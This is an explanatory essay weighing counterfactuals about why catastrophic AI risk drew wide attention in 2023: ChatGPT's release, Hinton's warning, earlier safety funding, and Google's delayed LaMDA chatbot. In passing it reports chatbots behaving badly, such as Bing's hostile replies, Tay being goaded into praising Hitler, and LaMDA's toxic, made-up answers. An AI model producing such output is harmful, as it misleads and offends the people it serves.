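# Would AI risk have drawn wide attention in 2023 without ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton's warning or earlier safety funding?

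## What happened in 2023 and how to judge a "what if"

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Researchers and philosophers had argued about it for decades, mostly among themselves, and a few philanthropists had paid for work on it. In 2023 the idea reached front pages, opinion polls and heads of government. People who took part have since credited ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton's warning or years of safety funding. Each explanation depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently.

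The main events came in this order:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, releases ChatGPT to the public.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft announces a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and early users soon publish hostile and erratic replies from it.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
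- 1 May: news breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has left Google and is warning of the technology's dangers.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes the extinction statement, a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 1–2 November: the British government hosts an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a letter, it can continue the letter by producing one likely word after another. A chatbot lets a person type questions to such a model and read its answers, much as in a messaging app. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a model that "interacts in a conversational way" and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, which the company had trained to follow written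 instructions. The underlying technique was therefore older than ChatGPT. The launch in November 2022 let the public use it through conversation, free of charge.

### Three outcomes

"Wide attention" can mean general attention to AI, attention to catastrophic AI risk, or government action on that risk. People often conflate the three and then credit a factor that mattered a great deal to one of them with causing them all.

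Press coverage from the time suggests that the public could be absorbed in AI without giving extinction much thought. On the day of the extinction statement, Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reviewed the worries that had grown since ChatGPT's release. Most concerned misinformation, bias, copyright, plagiarism and political influence. The idea that AI systems might develop humanlike abilities and use them maliciously came last, labelled "science fictionish". The linguist Emily Bender, whom Goudarzi quotes, accused the industry of raising false alarms about monsters to distract people from data theft and energy use. If Bender was right, attention to extinction risk partly competed with attention to other concerns about AI.

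The extinction statement came six months after ChatGPT, when AI had already been in the news for months, so it cannot have been necessary for general attention. It also cannot have created the public opinion that existed before its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited an existing poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. The statement may still have mattered a good deal to governments. Likewise, a civil servant who happened to know the field could have been indispensable to a country's policy without affecting how many people tried a chatbot.

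### Necessary factors, accelerators and substitutes

In a hypothetical example, a bin is smouldering in an office corridor at night. Ana smells the smoke and presses the alarm button at 10:00. The fire will reach the stairs at 10:05.

If Ana is alone in the building, her press is a necessary factor, meaning that without it the outcome would not have happened within the period considered. The alarm's battery is also necessary, whoever presses the button. If a colleague, Ben, is on a distant floor and would have reached the button at ten past ten, Ana's press is an accelerator, since without it the alarm would still have rung, but later. Her press is still necessary, though, for an alarm before the fire reaches the stairs. The label depends on the period, so a claim that omits the period is incomplete. For example, an event that moved government action from 2025 to 2023 was necessary for action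 in 2023 and an accelerator of action by 2030.

If Ben is closer, he and Ana might press two separate buttons at the same instant. The alarm is then overdetermined, which means that several causes were present and each was enough to produce the outcome alone. Or Ben might be one step behind Ana with his arm already raised, and lower it when he sees her reach for her button. This is pre-emption, which means that one cause produced the outcome before a waiting substitute could.

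The test that most people try first fails in cases of pre-emption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the version that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973. When two distinct events both occurred, one causally depends on the other if and only if it would not have occurred without the other. Without Ana, Ben would have rung the bell a second later, so the ringing did not depend on her. Without Ben, Ana would still have rung it, so it did not depend on him either. By this test, neither of them caused the bell to ring, even though Ana rang it.

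Lewis tried to fix this by following the chain link by link. By the time current is flowing from Ana's button, Ben has dropped his arm, so the bell then depends on the current, and the current depends on Ana. This works when Ben gives up early, but it fails when he carries on and presses his button just after the bell has started, because his press would then have rung the bell whichever link in Ana's chain was missing. Lewis revised the theory for decades, but critics kept finding cases that it got wrong.

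Companies racing to release similar products are in much the same position as Ana and Ben. It can be true both that ChatGPT set off the wide attention to AI risk and that the attention would have come without it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an event that only hastens an outcome counts as its cause. One view is that it does, because the time is part of what the outcome is. The ten o'clock alarm is then a different event from a ten-past-ten alarm, and Ana caused the one that occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis resisted this as a general policy. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes the time of death, so the policy would make the dinner a cause of death. In Jonathan Bennett's example, December rain keeps a forest from burning in January, and it burns in February instead. Intuitively, the rain caused the delay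 but not the fire. Most people are more willing to call something a cause if it hastens an event than if it delays one, and there is no agreed explanation of why. For the events of 2023, the size of the shift probably matters more than whether we call something a cause, since bringing an outcome forward by three months is very different from bringing it forward by fifteen years.

In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, Reiss argues that historians who use "what if" reasoning are looking for what made a difference, even when they talk about causes. For instance, they agree that Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination was part of the chain of events that led to the First World War, but argue about whether the war would have happened without it. Reiss defends this focus because a policy that changes nothing is useless, whatever its place in the chain.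 The same reasoning applies to safety funding, meaning the money given before 2023 to research, advocacy and policy work on catastrophic AI risk. A donor who wants to know what that funding achieved has to ask what would have happened without it.

### Tests for a historical counterfactual

Nobody can rerun 2023 without ChatGPT, so its effect has to be judged indirectly. In 1905, the German sociologist Max Weber proposed mentally removing or altering one component of the past, then asking what "would be expected" to follow, given what is known about how people generally behave. According to Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, there is no other way to assess a claim that one event was necessary for another.

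Anyone can imagine any alternative history, so Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in a collection first published in 1996, proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Virmajoki (2020) discusses all six in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*: clarity about what changes and what follows, logical consistency, a minimal rewrite of history, agreement with established theory, agreement with established statistics, and implications that someone can check against the real world. Levy treats the last two as parts of agreement with theory, and asks only for consistency with the evidence when good statistics do not exist, which is usually the case.

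Minimal rewrite is the rule that a counterfactual should change as little of the real past as possible. "What if Al Gore had won in 2000?" easily meets this rule, because a small number of Florida ballots would have made him president. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 breaks it, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the consequences. Levy adds that a counterfactual is better the more likely the imagined event looked beforehand and the less likely the real one did.

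Philosophers and historians disagree about how to make the imagined change. Lewis would insert a small miracle just before the event and leave earlier history alone. Historians, on Reiss's account, ask what would have made the change likely. To get a firmer British line against Hitler in 1938, one historian replaces Neville Chamberlain with a known hawk such as Winston Churchill. But Churchill would probably also have rearmed faster, which could have affected the war separately, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the firmer line. Virmajoki sides with Lewis. To work out what he would have eaten without oatmeal in the kitchen, Virmajoki would remove only the oatmeal, rather than imagine a missed trip to the shop, which would have removed the bread as well. Virmajoki also denies that the change must always be plausible, since a far-fetched one can still reveal a real explanation,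 though evidence about it is much harder to find.

Anyone who poses a "what if" has to state the causal links between the change and the result, and those links have to be compatible. The standard cautionary example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's estimate of how America would have grown without railroads. Fogel supposed that other technologies, including the motor car, would have developed in their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railroads. Short causal chains are also safer than long ones, because five steps that are each 80 percent likely, given the step before, have only about a 33 percent chance of all happening.

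A what-if must also fit the known facts. Frank Harvey tested the common belief that a President Gore would have kept the United States out of Iraq. He examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the state of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. A small, plausible change can leave the result the same. Levy asks analysts to look for events that would have returned history to its old course. Many accounts of the Vietnam War, for example, give weight to the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a trigger for escalation. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that without that attack, another trigger would soon have come along.

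The claim "Without ChatGPT, nobody would have worried about AI" is a badly posed counterfactual about 2023 because it does not specify which of the three outcomes is meant, by when, or why ChatGPT is absent. If language models were too weak to support ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 would be absent too, and the claim would be about a whole technology. Assuming that OpenAI could not build ChatGPT in November but still released GPT-4 on schedule in March would repeat Fogel's mistake. If OpenAI's managers held ChatGPT back because it frightened them, their fear might have reached the newspapers anyway, which is the Churchill problem again.

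Suppose that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI's managers had delayed the chat interface by a year for some ordinary business reason, with every AI company's work up to that point unchanged. Would any government have convened an international summit on catastrophic AI risk by the end of 2023? This version of the question is better because it changes one small thing and specifies an outcome with a deadline. Anyone posing it must still decide whether GPT-4 reaches the public in March 2023 anyway. Virmajoki thinks either choice can be interesting, as long as it is stated.

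In the proposed chain of events, a popular chatbot draws the attention of the press and politicians to AI, their interest leads them to listen to warnings of catastrophe, and the warnings prompt a government to act. Each step should have left evidence. If a popular chatbot was enough to make people worry about catastrophe, coverage of extinction risk should have climbed in December 2022 and January 2023, before the pause letter. If coverage jumped only after the letter and Hinton's warning, the chatbot was not enough on its own. Without ChatGPT, another company's chatbot might also have had the same effect.

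### Hindsight and interest

Few professional historians have written about 2023, so most judgements come from participants, journalists and commentators. Their memories are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand once you know it happened. Levy gives the example of the end of the Cold War, which seemed highly improbable before it happened and overdetermined afterwards. Working through alternative histories reduces this bias somewhat.

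ChatGPT's launch is prone to the bias because its success now looks so natural. According to reporting that Willison (2023) quoted a year later, the launch was so minor that many OpenAI employees did not notice it. One employee said that some who did notice bet on how many people would use the product in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it reached 1 million within five days. The story of the betting pool rests on one person's recollection, so it is limited evidence. Still, if people inside the company were wrong by a factor of ten about the first week, later claims that the world was obviously ready for a chatbot deserve some suspicion.

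The other difficulty is that people construct what Levy calls "counterfactuals of convenience" to support the interpretation or politics they already prefer. Four years after voting to authorise force in Iraq, Hillary Clinton said that the vote would have been different with later knowledge. That claim was convenient for her, though it may well be true.

*Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) examines four supposed turning points between the United States and China and finds that changing them alters expert forecasts very little. Had Taiwan spent more on its defence, the school of thought most alarmed about China would have put the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years at 32 percent instead of 39. Scoblic and his colleagues inferred these probabilities from interviews and published writing, and they call the exercise a pilot,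 so the numbers are rough. Drawing on the psychologist Leon Festinger, they explain that experts fix on such moments because people would rather justify a position they have taken in public than find out whether it was right.

People's interests could bias their explanations of 2023. Funders and the organisations they paid have a motive to believe that early money made the difference. Signatories of the open letters would like their signatures to have counted, and OpenAI's staff may like to think that releasing ChatGPT alerted the world. Critics who regard talk of extinction as an industry distraction have a motive to credit publicity over argument. Any of them may still be right, but a forecast written down in November 2022, or a funder's admission that the money changed little, is better evidence than a confident account from 2024 in which the speaker's own work was decisive.

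## Four views of what the surge depended on

People who explain the 2023 surge in attention to AI risk mostly credit one of four things: OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, the technology behind it, the scientists who spoke up afterwards, or the earlier work of campaigners and funders. Many people hold two of these views, but each view has different implications for what would have happened otherwise.

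### The release view

Google, like OpenAI, had a capable language model in late 2022. Its model, PaLM, was probably the most powerful in the world for a time, but Google had not turned it into a product. That December, Google's managers told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's. OpenAI had already offered ChatGPT's predecessors to programmers, and safety researchers were studying them, but most other people had no easy way to try them. The surge in public attention therefore depended on a company's decision to offer a chatbot to everyone, as OpenAI did, rather than on a scientific advance.

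Andrew Critch, who had worked on catastrophic AI risk for about twelve years, gave an approving version of this view in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch thinks OpenAI reduced the risk, mainly because its products were useful enough to interest people and flawed enough to make the public debate concrete. He also thinks its testimony to Congress helped, compared with a world where the company had been less open or had never existed. He held this view even though he had signed the pause letter and put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20 percent. He warned that piling criticism on OpenAI was "shooting the messenger", because it would teach other companies to reveal less.

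Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, also thinks OpenAI made an enormous difference, but he judges the company more harshly. In *AI 14 a very good sentence*, written in the week of the extinction statement, he imagines a world without OpenAI. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, works quietly and slowly, under little pressure to release anything. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, does not exist. Microsoft deploys nothing, Meta does far less, investors spend much less, and Mowshowitz writes about architecture instead of AI. He thinks the race that OpenAI set off outweighs everything else it did. Yet he assumes that someone else would have reached the same point "sooner or later". That would make OpenAI a necessary factor for a surge in 2023, but only an accelerator over some longer, unspecified period.

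Mowshowitz's scenario removes OpenAI entirely, which is a much bigger change than delaying ChatGPT's launch. By November 2022, Anthropic existed and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so many of the pressures missing from his scenario would still have been present if ChatGPT had come later. His scenario therefore better supports the claim that OpenAI mattered than the claim that ChatGPT's launch did.

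### The technology view

The opposing view is that a public shock was coming anyway and OpenAI only determined when. In response to the complaint that OpenAI spurred its competitors, the forum post *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* says that this "was going to happen whenever an equivalent AI was released".

There are good reasons to believe this. Other laboratories knew the methods behind ChatGPT, and companies usually want to sell an impressive new product. A laboratory that held its product back risked losing the market to the first that did not, so a long delay would have required every capable company to wait. In the fire alarm example, Google would be Ben, one step behind Ana with his arm already raised.

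A delay might have made the shock bigger. Researchers would have kept improving the technology and buying more computing power, so the first chatbot the public met would have been more capable. The same forum post leaves open whether an earlier or a later release is more dangerous, but calls OpenAI's policy of deploying early "less crazy" than it had once seemed. OpenAI defended the policy on similar grounds, saying that gradual releases would give people and policymakers time to understand AI and regulate it. At least one sceptic has asked whether the company came up with that reason afterwards. Many OpenAI employees reportedly did not notice the launch of ChatGPT, so the company probably did not intend it as a warning.

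### An argument over credit

Critch published his post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had been discussing catastrophic AI risk for more than a decade. His praise for OpenAI started an argument in the comments about whether the company deserved credit for raising the alarm.

Kaj Sotala, a long-standing member of the forum, agreed with Critch and called ChatGPT "by far, the best thing to happen to AI x-risk [existential risk] discussion" since the essays around which the forum grew up. Sotala wrote that it had once seemed plausible that the public would not believe in the danger until AI was too advanced for a response to help. ChatGPT made AI look real to a vast number of people, and its blunders showed how hard it is to make such a system behave as intended. If the same product had come later, Sotala argued, more cheap computing power would have been available and there would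 have been less time to act on the warning.

Wei Dai, another veteran of the forum, pointed out that by this logic Microsoft deserved even more praise, because its Bing chatbot behaved worse than ChatGPT and the company had visibly put profit ahead of caution, which made the danger more obvious. Mowshowitz agreed that Bing had been useful to everyone, and found it odd that Critch wanted to reward OpenAI and punish its partner. Sotala replied that ChatGPT was more worrying because it looked like a serious attempt at safety that still failed, while Bing just looked botched. Sotala added that most popular articles seemed to be about ChatGPT, but admitted to not having checked this impression with any laypeople.

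The other side replied that such a product was coming anyway. One commenter passed on an argument from a private chat that the alarm was a good effect of OpenAI's releases but might have come without them. Suppose the public becomes alarmed when AI reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI brings that level forward by two years and, by stoking competition, does the same for every later level. The warning comes earlier, but so does the danger, and the time between them is no longer than before. OpenAI would then deserve blame for the race and little credit for the alarm.

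The person who posted this argument accepted only part of it. Google and others were probably about six months from releasing their own chatbots. But ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 came within four months of one another, and slower releases might have let people get used to AI without being startled. If so, other products could have replaced any one of the three but not the effect of their rapid sequence. The simple form of the technology view does not account for that possibility.

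Another commenter argued that OpenAI deserved no credit for the alarm because it had helped cause the danger, and used two deliberately crude models to explain why. In the first, only the price of computing power holds AI back, so human-level AI arrives on a fixed date and releasing weaker systems early gives the world more warning without bringing that date closer. In the second, progress depends on new ideas, and OpenAI's bet on training ever larger models brought both the warning and the danger closer. The commenter thought reality was nearer to the second model, and guessed that without OpenAI's research the world would have waited another three to seven years for something like ChatGPT.

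Sotala doubted that those extra years would have helped much. Research done before anyone understood language models often assumed that an AI would work like a conventional computer program, and most of it would have been a dead end. On this argument, the years that matter are those between the arrival of systems worth studying and the arrival of dangerous ones.

The two guesses about delay don't conflict, because they are about different changes to history. The guess of six months applies if ChatGPT had launched late, and the guess of three to seven years applies if OpenAI had never existed. Google could have been six months from a release because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that large models were worth building. Neither commenter offered much evidence for their number.

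### The scientists view

Most of the press coverage that Goudarzi reviewed was about harms other than catastrophe, which suggests that both sides of that argument were wrong to assume a striking chatbot would make people worry about catastrophe. On the scientists view, chatbots made AI a big story, and respected people in the field then shifted its focus to extinction.

The best evidence for this is that the same idea was received differently when different people backed it. In March 2023 a reporter at the White House asked about a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had spent two decades on the subject, that everyone on Earth would die. People laughed. The question came up there again after Hinton, the heads of the three leading AI companies and hundreds of academics had signed the extinction statement, and Mowshowitz noted that no one laughed this time. CNN and *The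 New York Times* put extinction at the centre of their reports. The organisers kept the statement to one sentence, which also suggests they thought the names mattered more than the detail. One reader supposed that this was the strongest wording all the important signatories would accept.

This comparison is imperfect because two months of other news, including Hinton's departure from Google, separated the two briefings. The statement cannot have started the British government's interest, because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, responded to it by saying he had already raised AI safety with the companies and at a G7 meeting.

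Some critics accept that famous signatories made the difference but distrust their motives. Ryan Calo, a law professor, suspected, like Emily Bender, that talk of extinction was a distraction, and added that it has few downsides for companies and makes their products sound powerful. Calo granted that many signatories were sincere. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, replied that more than 250 of them were university professors with no products to promote. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that many people in the field had long held such fears in private. Both sides assume that the signatories' standing affected how people heard them.

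A researcher then working at OpenAI suggested instead, on a forum, that people take the risk from AI seriously in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of human-level AI. The researcher gave Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as examples. If that is right, scientists became concerned because AI systems improved, and they then persuaded everyone else. Hinton's warning would then have been a result of advances in the technology. It could still have been necessary for the wider attention, unless other eminent people were about to say the same thing.

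### The groundwork view

Two nonprofits, rather than Bengio or Hinton, organised the pause letter and published the extinction statement, and both existed before ChatGPT. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the pause letter drew heavy media coverage and more than 30,000 signatures, as well as angry criticism from many people who worked on AI policy. On the groundwork view, ChatGPT prompted the surge in attention, but years of funding had already produced the arguments in such documents, the organisations that issued them and the staff who could explain them to a minister.

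Critch did some of this groundwork himself. From about 2010 he helped to found a training centre, a grant-making fund and a charity that supported researchers, and he worked at two research institutes in Berkeley. When the extinction statement came out, Cate Hall, a supporter, wrote that she was grateful to friends who had worked on the problem for a decade "in the face of mockery or indifference". Other supporters credit the movement with staffing government AI safety institutes, setting up independent organisations to test AI models and training hundreds of people for jobs in the field.

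Critics and supporters of the movement often agree that it was influential. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has argued that a well-funded network manufactured a panic. Supporters who point to the same network say that it prepared society for a real danger. The two camps disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility, and therefore about whether paying people to work on it before the public cared showed foresight or bought undue influence over policy. Their agreement about the network's influence is some evidence for it, because they have opposite reasons to want the story to be true, but both also have a reason to exaggerate it.

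Some people inside the movement also think its influence was large and possibly harmful. They suspect that early warnings about powerful AI made ambitious people want to build it, and that members of the movement helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic get started. If so, it is hard even to make the claim that nothing would have changed without safety funding, because ChatGPT might not have existed without it.

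Evidence on policy work is particularly hard to get. The same OpenAI researcher said that people working quietly in Washington cannot discuss their part in successes such as presidential orders on AI, so outsiders probably undervalue their work. That may be true, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

Doubters say the public never needed any of this. One pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, and supposed that the Pope and the United Nations would have issued much the same warnings once language models became impressive. The films help explain why the idea was already familiar in 2023. They do less to explain why a list of respectable signatories was ready within six months of ChatGPT's release, or who would have advised governments on what to do.

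### What each view implies for the four scenarios

Few people who hold these views have said what they would expect in each alternative history. The entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| | Google releases its chatbot first | ChatGPT comes a year later | Hinton stays silent | No earlier safety funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release view** | The same surge follows, but Google would have been unlikely to move first | All three outcomes slip by about a year, because no rival fills the gap | Little changes | Little changes, provided OpenAI still exists |
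| **Technology view** | The same surge follows, on Google's date | A rival's chatbot sets off the surge within months | Little changes, because other scientists see the same systems and speak up | Little changes, because the systems themselves make people worry |
| **Scientists view** | General attention is the same, but fear of extinction still waits for eminent scientists | General attention waits for a popular chatbot, and fear of extinction for the scientists it alarms | General attention is the same, but fear of extinction is weaker or later and governments do less | Scientists still make news, with fewer joint statements behind them |
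| **Groundwork view** | The same surge and similar policies follow, because campaigners are ready for any trigger | The same response comes whenever a popular chatbot does | Campaigners find other prominent names, and little changes | People notice AI, but extinction stays a fringe worry and governments deal with other harms |

Most of the differences in the table come from four disagreements. One is whether substitutes for ChatGPT were ready. A substitute needed both a working system and managers willing to release it, and Google could have had the system for years without being willing to release it. People who hold the release view think such willingness was rare, while those who hold the technology view think competition would soon have produced it.

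They also disagree about whether chatbots alone raise fear of extinction. Yudkowsky, whose life's work was part of the groundwork, had reason to credit the arguments instead, but he has written that ChatGPT changed which opinions about AI would earn a person contemptuous looks. People who hold the scientists or groundwork view think chatbots made the fear respectable but not common.

People who credit the scientists think the messenger's standing mattered, while those who credit the technology think it hardly did. Those who credit the groundwork can agree that standing mattered and still think Hinton was replaceable, provided that someone of similar rank would have signed. The scenario in which only Hinton stays silent therefore tests his personal importance more than it tests whether standing mattered.

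The last disagreement is about governments. A minister might read about the risk of extinction from AI in June 2023 and ask officials for a plan by the autumn. If advisers who have thought about the problem for years already work in government or are easy to reach, the minister may get a summit and an institute to test AI models. Without them, the minister might get much the same plan a year later, or a plan about copyright and deepfakes.

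## If Google had released its chatbot first

Google employees were talking to a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT existed, and some spent years asking to release it. Whether it could readily have taken ChatGPT's place depends on how close they came to getting it released.

### From Meena to LMChat

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, began a side project at Google to build a program that could hold a convincing conversation. The fullest account of what followed is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (March 2023), which draws on people who knew the work. Google trained the program, Meena, on 40 billion words of social-media conversation and first described it in a 2020 research paper. Its makers wanted to let outsiders use it, at least in the limited way OpenAI had shared GPT-2, an early language model, with researchers.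 Google's leaders refused because they thought Meena fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The team gave the program more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. According to AIwire (2023), LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of text. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers try it, then to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The team behind Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not let the public talk to it.

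Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference in May 2021. LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto in one and a paper aeroplane in the other. Later that year Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but would not promise to release the chatbot. They left and founded a start-up, Character, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.

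In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, a limited trial in which members of the public could use LaMDA for a few set purposes, including a conversation about dogs. That September, Willison (2022) noticed that people could get LaMDA to discuss anything they liked if they asked it to add something about dogs at the end. So for at least two months before ChatGPT's release, a small number of people outside Google could chat fairly freely with LaMDA.

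DeepMind seems to have had a chatbot of its own. On 2 August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's coding tool Codex and once worked at DeepMind, posted on X about LMChat, a DeepMind project. The AI Daily Brief's *Google’s AI Leadership Shakeup* (2026) quotes the post, which describes LMChat as "Basically chatgpt one year before it came out". Sottiaux wrote that Google was too nervous to release it, and that DeepMind could not ship products that might disrupt Google's business. A Chinese report on the post, 凤凰网's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), adds that the project's code name later changed.

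This is one person's memory of events almost five years earlier. DeepMind certainly had a chatbot, Sparrow, by the start of 2023. The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* reported that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said then that the company might offer it to selected testers that year. Sparrow makes it easy to believe that LMChat existed, but doesn't show how good LMChat was in 2021.

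The claim that Google was about to launch comes mainly from Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired in July 2022 after he said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. In the Fox Business story, Lemoine said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. In 2023 he told Futurism that Google had been "on the verge of releasing something in the fall of 2022", and that his safety concerns were part of the reason it didn't. These could be two separate plans. In both accounts Lemoine's own warnings helped stop the launch, which is the sort of convenient counterfactual that Levy warns about.

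However, a statement from before ChatGPT suggests that Google was unlikely to release a free chatbot to everyone in autumn 2022. In early November, the Associated Press asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, about access to such systems. O'Brien (2023) reports in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* that Ghahramani said Google did not want people to be able to mass-produce text and images without controls, "not at this stage", and that it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later, so hindsight cannot have influenced his answer. His answer does not rule out a controlled release like AI Test Kitchen.

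### Why Google held back

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, says Google held back its chatbot for fear of bad publicity. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users quickly goaded it into supporting Hitler. According to Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade said in October 2023 that Tay still influenced Google's decisions, and that Google's leaders always considered public relations while OpenAI's mostly did not. Nemade had given TheWrap a similar explanation within days of ChatGPT's launch, for *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, so he did not invent it later, once the outcome was known.

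Pichai puts more weight on quality. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he called LaMDA an early version of ChatGPT, but said Google had no complete version trained with human feedback. OpenAI had used this method on ChatGPT: people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. The LaMDA that Pichai saw was "a lot more toxic", and he thinks years of running a search engine had given Google a higher standard for what it could release.

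Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, says in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that about half the people at Google thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business. The other half, including Suleyman, saw it as the future of search and were "desperate" to ship it. In an account of LMChat, Sottiaux also gives Google's existing business as a reason for holding back.

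These reasons could all be true, since a confident wrong answer from Google would have been a quality problem, an embarrassment and a threat to the trust that brings people to its search engine. But they imply very different delays. Engineers can make a chatbot less toxic in a few months. If the main obstacle was a conflict with the search business, improving the chatbot would have made it worse, because Google earns its money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers their questions gives them less reason to click.

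### A few months later, or not at all

Pichai has said that Google would have launched anyway. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him at a 2025 conference as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have released its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". On the podcast in 2026, he put the gap at about nine months. But Nemade is convinced that Google would have withheld the technology if OpenAI had not forced it to act.

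Pichai was in charge, so he is the better witness to what Google intended. But a chief executive would find it much more comfortable to say that the chatbot wasn't ready than that Google was afraid or was protecting its advertising, and nobody can check a launch date that he only had in mind. Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he cannot have seen the plans for 2022 from the inside, and he would naturally like to think that a product he had managed was ready for the world.

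Suleyman and Sottiaux have similar motives. Both wanted, or at least stand to get, credit for having seen the future early, and both now work for Google's competitors, Suleyman as head of AI at Microsoft and Sottiaux at OpenAI. Suleyman's experience also suggests that willingness to release a chatbot was not enough to be first. He left Google, co-founded Inflection and raised about $1.5 billion, but its chatbot still came out after ChatGPT.

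Google's conduct before November 2022 fits Nemade's view better. It turned down a limited release of Meena and a public demo of LaMDA. It also rejected the pleas of the two engineers who knew the system best, and let both of them leave. But it was slowly opening up. AI Test Kitchen went further than anything Google had allowed in 2021, and Elizabeth Reid, a vice president for search, told the Fox Business reporters that staff had been demonstrating search products with LaMDA-like answers internally since early 2022. Google was probably moving more towards AI-written answers in its search engine than towards a separate chatbot.

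After ChatGPT's launch, Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and less than ten weeks after the launch, on 6 February 2023, it announced a test version of Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) reported. It could hardly have moved that fast without a nearly usable system. It had lacked a reason to accept the risk of releasing one, and a competitor gave it that reason. Lemoine had predicted this in December 2022, when he told TheWrap that Google would "bite the bullet" if a rival became a real threat. He also predicted that LaMDA would easily beat ChatGPT. Bard did not, although it used a lightweight version of LaMDA.

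The two forecasts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Nemade was describing a Google with no close competitor, and that Google might well have waited for years. By late 2022 Google had close competitors, with Character already open to the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude working but unreleased. Some rival would probably have pushed Google into launching during 2023. Even on Pichai's account, though, Google would have launched after November 2022. It would have gone first only if its managers had changed their minds or OpenAI had been late.

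### What a Google launch would have changed

The smallest plausible change to history is that Google dropped AI Test Kitchen's topic limits in September 2022 and let anyone use LaMDA for free, while OpenAI's plans up to that day stayed the same. Approving Meena's release in 2020 would be a much larger change, because De Freitas and Shazeer might then have stayed at Google and every competitor would have had two more years to react.

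Google would probably have released a tamer product than ChatGPT. Its managers were worried about another Tay, so they would have made the chatbot refuse many requests and restricted it further at the first scandal. If ChatGPT's blunders were as instructive as Kaj Sotala thought, a chatbot that mostly declined to answer would have taught people less. If Google had instead released the toxic version that Pichai remembers, it would have blundered quickly, but the company might have withdrawn it within days.

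The business press would also have had a less dramatic story. With ChatGPT, journalists could write about a start-up that had frightened one of the most powerful companies in the world. A new chatbot from Google would have looked more like an improvement to Google Assistant, and Google would have had no reason to declare a code red, as it did over ChatGPT.

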